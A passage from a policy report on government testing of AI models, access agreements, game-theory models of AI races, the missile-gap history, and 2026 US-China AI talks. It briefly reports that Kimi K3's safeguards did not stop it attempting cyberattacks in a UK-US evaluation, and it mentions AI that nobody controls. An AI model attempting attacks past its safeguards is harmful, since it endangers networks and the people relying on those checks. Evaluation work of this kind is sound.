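Adan and colleagues found no published exercise by the whole network after July 2025. Smaller groups have been more active. Singapore's institute and a partner ran a follow-up on agents that leak data during routine work. In October 2026 the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, a two-day meeting of 30 people, according to 日本時事新聞.

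The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was the most prominent of these smaller projects. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored low on hacking and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In earlier tests, four closed models had already completed AISI's whole simulated network attack, the best of them in seven attempts out of ten, compared with one for Kimi K3.

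In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested unreleased American models. By 2026 their published joint work was on a Chinese model. They named it and compared it with American models, whereas the network's third exercise had replaced the models' names with letters.

### Access to the newest models

The British and American governments appear to be the only ones that have published tests of Mythos-class models, meaning Anthropic's Mythos series and others with similar hacking ability. Companies give governments early access by agreement, mostly with these two. Microsoft, for example, announced its American and British partnerships together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Other governments may have private arrangements.

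A government without an access agreement with the developer can test a closed model only as a customer. For part of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline worldwide, so such a government could not test them at all. Chinese open-weight models remained available. Japan could therefore test GLM-5.3, a rival's model, thoroughly, but had less access to an ally's most powerful models.

Some officials seek a model's findings rather than access to the model. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reports that Japan plans to ask American AI companies for the software vulnerabilities their models find. A list of these would let Japan repair its software, but it wouldn't let anyone check what else the models can do.

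American rules on pre-release testing could make allied access even harder. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* cited a technology industry source in May 2026 who wondered whether a 90-day government review would prevent companies from sharing a model with allies' testers. The final order shortened the review, but the same problem arose in September when the White House tried to have American officials test new models before AISI did. An ally that tests second has less time before release, and may have none if the first review takes all the time allowed.

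### Pooled or national testing

Sharing the work between countries helps most with languages. In the agent exercise, each institute marked results in one to three languages, and few governments could have found qualified staff for all nine. Sharing helps less with organisation, since experts from three institutes had to meet weekly during the pilot to reconcile scores on school mathematics. Dividing up the analysis also introduces new errors. In the report on agents, the detailed results show one model getting worse at higher randomness settings, but the summary names the other model.

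Pooled results are easier to trust when the testers work separately before comparing results, as they did in the pilot. If everyone uses one institute's tools, nine signatories may provide little more assurance than one. Independent reruns help, and Australia and Japan did some in the second exercise. They would be especially useful for comparisons between China and the United States, because both governments have an interest in the answer and a tester from Singapore or Canada has less of one.

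The need for secrecy is a reason for governments to test models separately rather than jointly. The network could share its work freely because it used mostly public benchmarks, and the models it named were ones anyone could download. Ten governments are more likely than one to leak a private benchmark or a method for getting dangerous biological advice from a model. Developers will also hesitate to lend an unreleased model to so many governments. Two or three governments with similar security rules could more realistically run such tests together, but most of the network's members would then depend on what those governments chose to tell them.

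Taiwan has even less to draw on. Its security bureau promises to share information with friendly countries, but because Taiwan is outside the network, the bureau has no regular group of foreign testers to repeat its inspections or question its choice of indicators.

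## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

Knowing how strong a rival is makes only some races safer, according to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. In other races, competitors who learn that they are nearly level take more risks than they would have if they hadn't known. Governments that test a rival's models usually assume that it is safer to know.

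### A model in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first.

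If the winner chose safety s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much less it values a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

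- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it on average.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ.

The laggard holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and e = 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The laggard then gains nothing by overtaking, because its expected payoff is 0.2 whether it stays behind (half of 0.4) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2). If the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

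For a real lead, Δ is the length of the lead divided by the time that complete safety would take. A Δ of 1 means that the laggard couldn't catch up even by dropping every precaution while the leader kept all of its own. If complete safety would take a developer a year, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month American lead gives a Δ of about 0.67. If it would take two months, Δ is 4, and the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead. By this reckoning, the United States had plenty of time for the 90-day reviews in the order that Trump called off.

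But companies choose how much testing to do, and an American company's closest competitor is often another American company. Comparisons between countries leave out this domestic competition. An eight-month lead over DeepSeek does little to reassure a developer that is only three weeks ahead of an American rival.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. They assumed that each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team can gain less by cutting corners on safety than when µ is small.

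A team that doesn't know even its own capability has to weigh an average gain against an average loss. With two teams, a team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each win in place of a loss is worth se, where s is the safety level. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(2e), so both teams choose that safety level, capped at 1.

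If a team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), again up to 1. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risks.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams, in percent:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
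|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 |

Complete ignorance is always the safest state, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble, but it is also the least realistic. In 2013 the researchers thought AI developers were close to this state, since they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026, however, can benchmark their own models and their competitors'.

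The more practical comparison is between knowing only one's own capability and knowing the rival's as well. At full enmity, knowing the rival's capability never makes the race safer, and it makes the race more dangerous once µ exceeds 1. At e = 0.5, it makes the race safer until µ reaches about 1.7 and more dangerous beyond that.

This is because the danger arises in different situations depending on whether capabilities are private or public. When they are private, a team gambles if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As µ grows, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ². When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind, and the chance of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/µ. Public knowledge helps in the remaining cases because a weak team that can see it is well ahead has no need to gamble.

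Adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging projects, and they suggest sharing technology and agreeing on common aims to reduce enmity. They note that keeping capabilities secret can hinder the trust that such agreements need.

### When luck matters

In this model the higher score always wins, so when two teams are level, the smallest cut in safety decides the race. Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version with two states. If a state's score is d higher than its rival's, its probability of winning is

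P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. Suppose two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of its safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% if m is 10, but only to 55% if m is 2.

This matters most in close races. At full enmity, if a state level with its rival cuts its safety, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about mε/4, and each extra win is worth s. The cut also adds a risk of ε in half of cases. The gain and the added risk balance at s = 2/m, so two evenly matched states choose a safety of 0.2 when m is 10 and complete safety when m is 2 or less. In the earlier model, they would choose no safety.

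Luck can therefore change whether public or private knowledge is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that for one typical set of values (µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above 6 and safer when it was below. As decisiveness falls, states that can see they are in a close race quickly become more careful because cutting corners gains them little, while states that know only their own strength adjust more slowly.

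The researchers expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the Americans and British could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and the project became faster and more secretive. The United States also entered the Second World War in that period, so the change could be due to decisiveness, enmity or both.

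It is hard to say which kind of race AI is. Developers have become good at predicting what more computing power will achieve, which suggests high decisiveness. But DeepSeek's success in 2025 suggests that an advantage in chips doesn't determine the outcome.

Risk also depends on who can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well as the winner's, risk rose, because each state received less of the benefit of its own caution. AI is closer to this version, since several companies test and release powerful models every year, and any of them can have an accident.

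A wide gap also becomes less reassuring if the laggard can do harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning to control it. In that model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits to deploy it until it has caught up with the leader. In a related model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wide gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The same eight-month lead could therefore calm a competition or make the country behind more desperate, depending on how hostile the rivals are.

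### Knowing the danger

These models concern what competitors know about one another's strength, and assume that everyone already knows how much risk a given shortcut brings. AI developers don't know this, and hazard testing exists largely to find it out. If a test shows two rivals that a shortcut is more dangerous than they thought, both have a reason to avoid it, even if neither learns who is ahead.

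In the models, developers also lose a unit of speed for every unit of safety they gain, but some precautions slow them much less. If a government finds a flaw that a developer can fix in an afternoon, the developer becomes safer with almost no delay. The case against knowing a rival's capability therefore applies mainly to comparative testing. It is weaker for hazard testing, although publishing a hazard score beside a rival's, as CAISI often does, shows both the hazard and how the rivals compare.

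### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States badly overestimated the Soviet Union's programme to build intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could carry nuclear warheads between the two countries. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by then the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959.

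By 1961, when American officials learned that they had been wrong, the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40.

The Soviet leadership had hoped that the United States would think itself hopelessly behind and give way. Instead, the United States, which was actually ahead, built missiles faster. This fits the case in which each side knows only its own capability, because a state that believes it is weak takes more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly disclosed its true capability.

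Events after 1961 make that less certain. The United States had produced more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after officials knew they were ahead. A programme started partly because of a false estimate can continue for other reasons, such as signed contracts or a wish to keep the lead. The atomic bomb project had followed a similar course. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one, but the project went on taking risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

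The Soviet Union also had a good reason to hide its weakness. If it had proved that it had only four missiles, it would have told the Americans how few targets they needed to destroy.

An accurate estimate of a rival's capability can also speed up a race. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The launch left no doubt about Soviet ability, and the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its secrecy avoided a race with neighbours who didn't know how far behind they were. The researchers chose these cases to fit the models, so the cases illustrate the models more than they test them.

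### The security dilemma and the cost of inspection

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The others respond, and all may end up worse off even though none wanted a conflict. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on strategy under uncertainty, points out that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another.

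AI testing can alarm a rival because a government can use a test of hacking ability for defence or attack. Chinese officials can't assume that the US National Security Agency tests models only to protect American networks. The steps China takes in response, such as the stronger AI security that its state security minister called for in September 2026, may in turn alarm officials in Washington.

States could reduce such fears by letting each other inspect their models, but inspections may reveal information a rival could exploit. Hatz describes work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex technology required more trust and technical cooperation, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

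Inspecting AI without exposing secrets is harder than counting missiles. A satellite photograph can show how many missiles a country has without helping anyone to build one. A full test of an unreleased model requires using it, which could give the inspector enough output to train another model to imitate it, a process called distillation. If the inspector also receives the weights, it has the model itself. The inspector's tasks can also show the inspected country which attacks worry the inspector or which software flaws it has found.

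A neutral tester could run agreed tests and report only whether a model passed a threshold. That would reveal much less, but a government that suspects cheating may want to see the details left out of the report.

Nuclear history also suggests that a country may distrust inspections proposed by a rival that is ahead. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would probably raise the same objection to a scheme that fixed each country's position in AI while the United States was eight months ahead.

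The gap between rivals might still be a basis for a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether such a pact can work depends on the size of the gap. The two sides would then need to agree roughly on its size, which is a reason to measure it.

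### Does the language of a race bias policy?

Some scholars think that calling AI development a race changes how governments act. In the 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that this language could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict.

The model in Armstrong and colleagues shows how this might happen. The leader's safety is Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity, so doubling enmity halves safety when the lead is small. A speech that persuades people that a rival's success would be catastrophic could do that without changing what either side can build. Exaggerated confidence about progress could have a similar effect by making a race seem more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned about this in 2023 and gave excitement over large language models as an example. That example is less convincing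 now, given how quickly those models have improved, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri's examples include Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed the same year. The ban's supporters said the United States would lose to China without it, but it did not become law.

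According to Abiri, the belief depends on three assumptions:

1. Speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Removing rules speeds up innovation.
3. The lead improves national security by more than the missing rules harm it.

Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These percentages are weak evidence, as is the AI Index's later figure of 2.7%. CAISI's estimate of the gap in months supports part of the argument better, since it implies that China matches any particular American model within a year. But a country that stays eight months ahead always gets new abilities first. Whether that counts as a lasting lead depends on what it can do with them in that time.

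Abiri argues that clear rules help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. The comparison shows that regulation doesn't always hold an industry back. It is weaker evidence about a particular rule, such as a review before release, which could delay a product without creating a market for a new one.

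The argument about security is stronger. Abiri expects reduced oversight to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, and later to help small groups develop biological weapons. Racing to surpass human capability could eventually produce AI that nobody controls. A lead over China does little to prevent any of these harms, since an American company's model can also leak.

Abiri also argues that the belief survives because it serves companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Abiri lists a 2025 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, among the works that challenge the arms-race narrative.

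One reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it, as China's 2017 strategy and the American chip controls show. A government that refused to compare itself with a rival, to avoid race language, could be taken by surprise or could overestimate the rival, as the US Air Force did. Abiri accepts that AI poses real national security challenges and disputes only the conclusion that rules should give way to speed.

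A government can measure a rival's models carefully without treating every delay at home as a defeat. It is harder to show how much the language of a race affects policy, because officials who want less regulation may use it to defend a choice they would have made anyway. For example, Trump cited the lead over China when he called off the 2026 testing order, but he soon signed a similar one.

Developers also have more freedom than the language of a race suggests. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that the company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

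### The talks of September and November 2026

Also that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but officials had met about AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. According to Roytburg, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

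In public, Trump showed less interest in new arrangements. Before meeting Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Xi sounded more cooperative and called for human control of AI.

Xi's state visit to Washington produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House announced the same two measures. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

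When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement, saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he added that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect this understanding. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

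None of these announcements provides for joint evaluations, an exchange of test results or access to each other's unreleased models. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it how capable the other's models are. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is also difficult to verify by testing a model, because it concerns how armed forces use the software.

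Some specialists wanted the talks to stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended exchanging technical best practices on shared problems such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, while keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposed regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea.

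Sharing methods in this way would avoid much of the inspection problem, because each country could learn to test its own models better without showing the other the results. However, neither could check what the other did with the advice.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with limits every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for verifying one another's commitments. Verification would probably require some form of shared testing, and the American and Chinese governments have not announced any plans for it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
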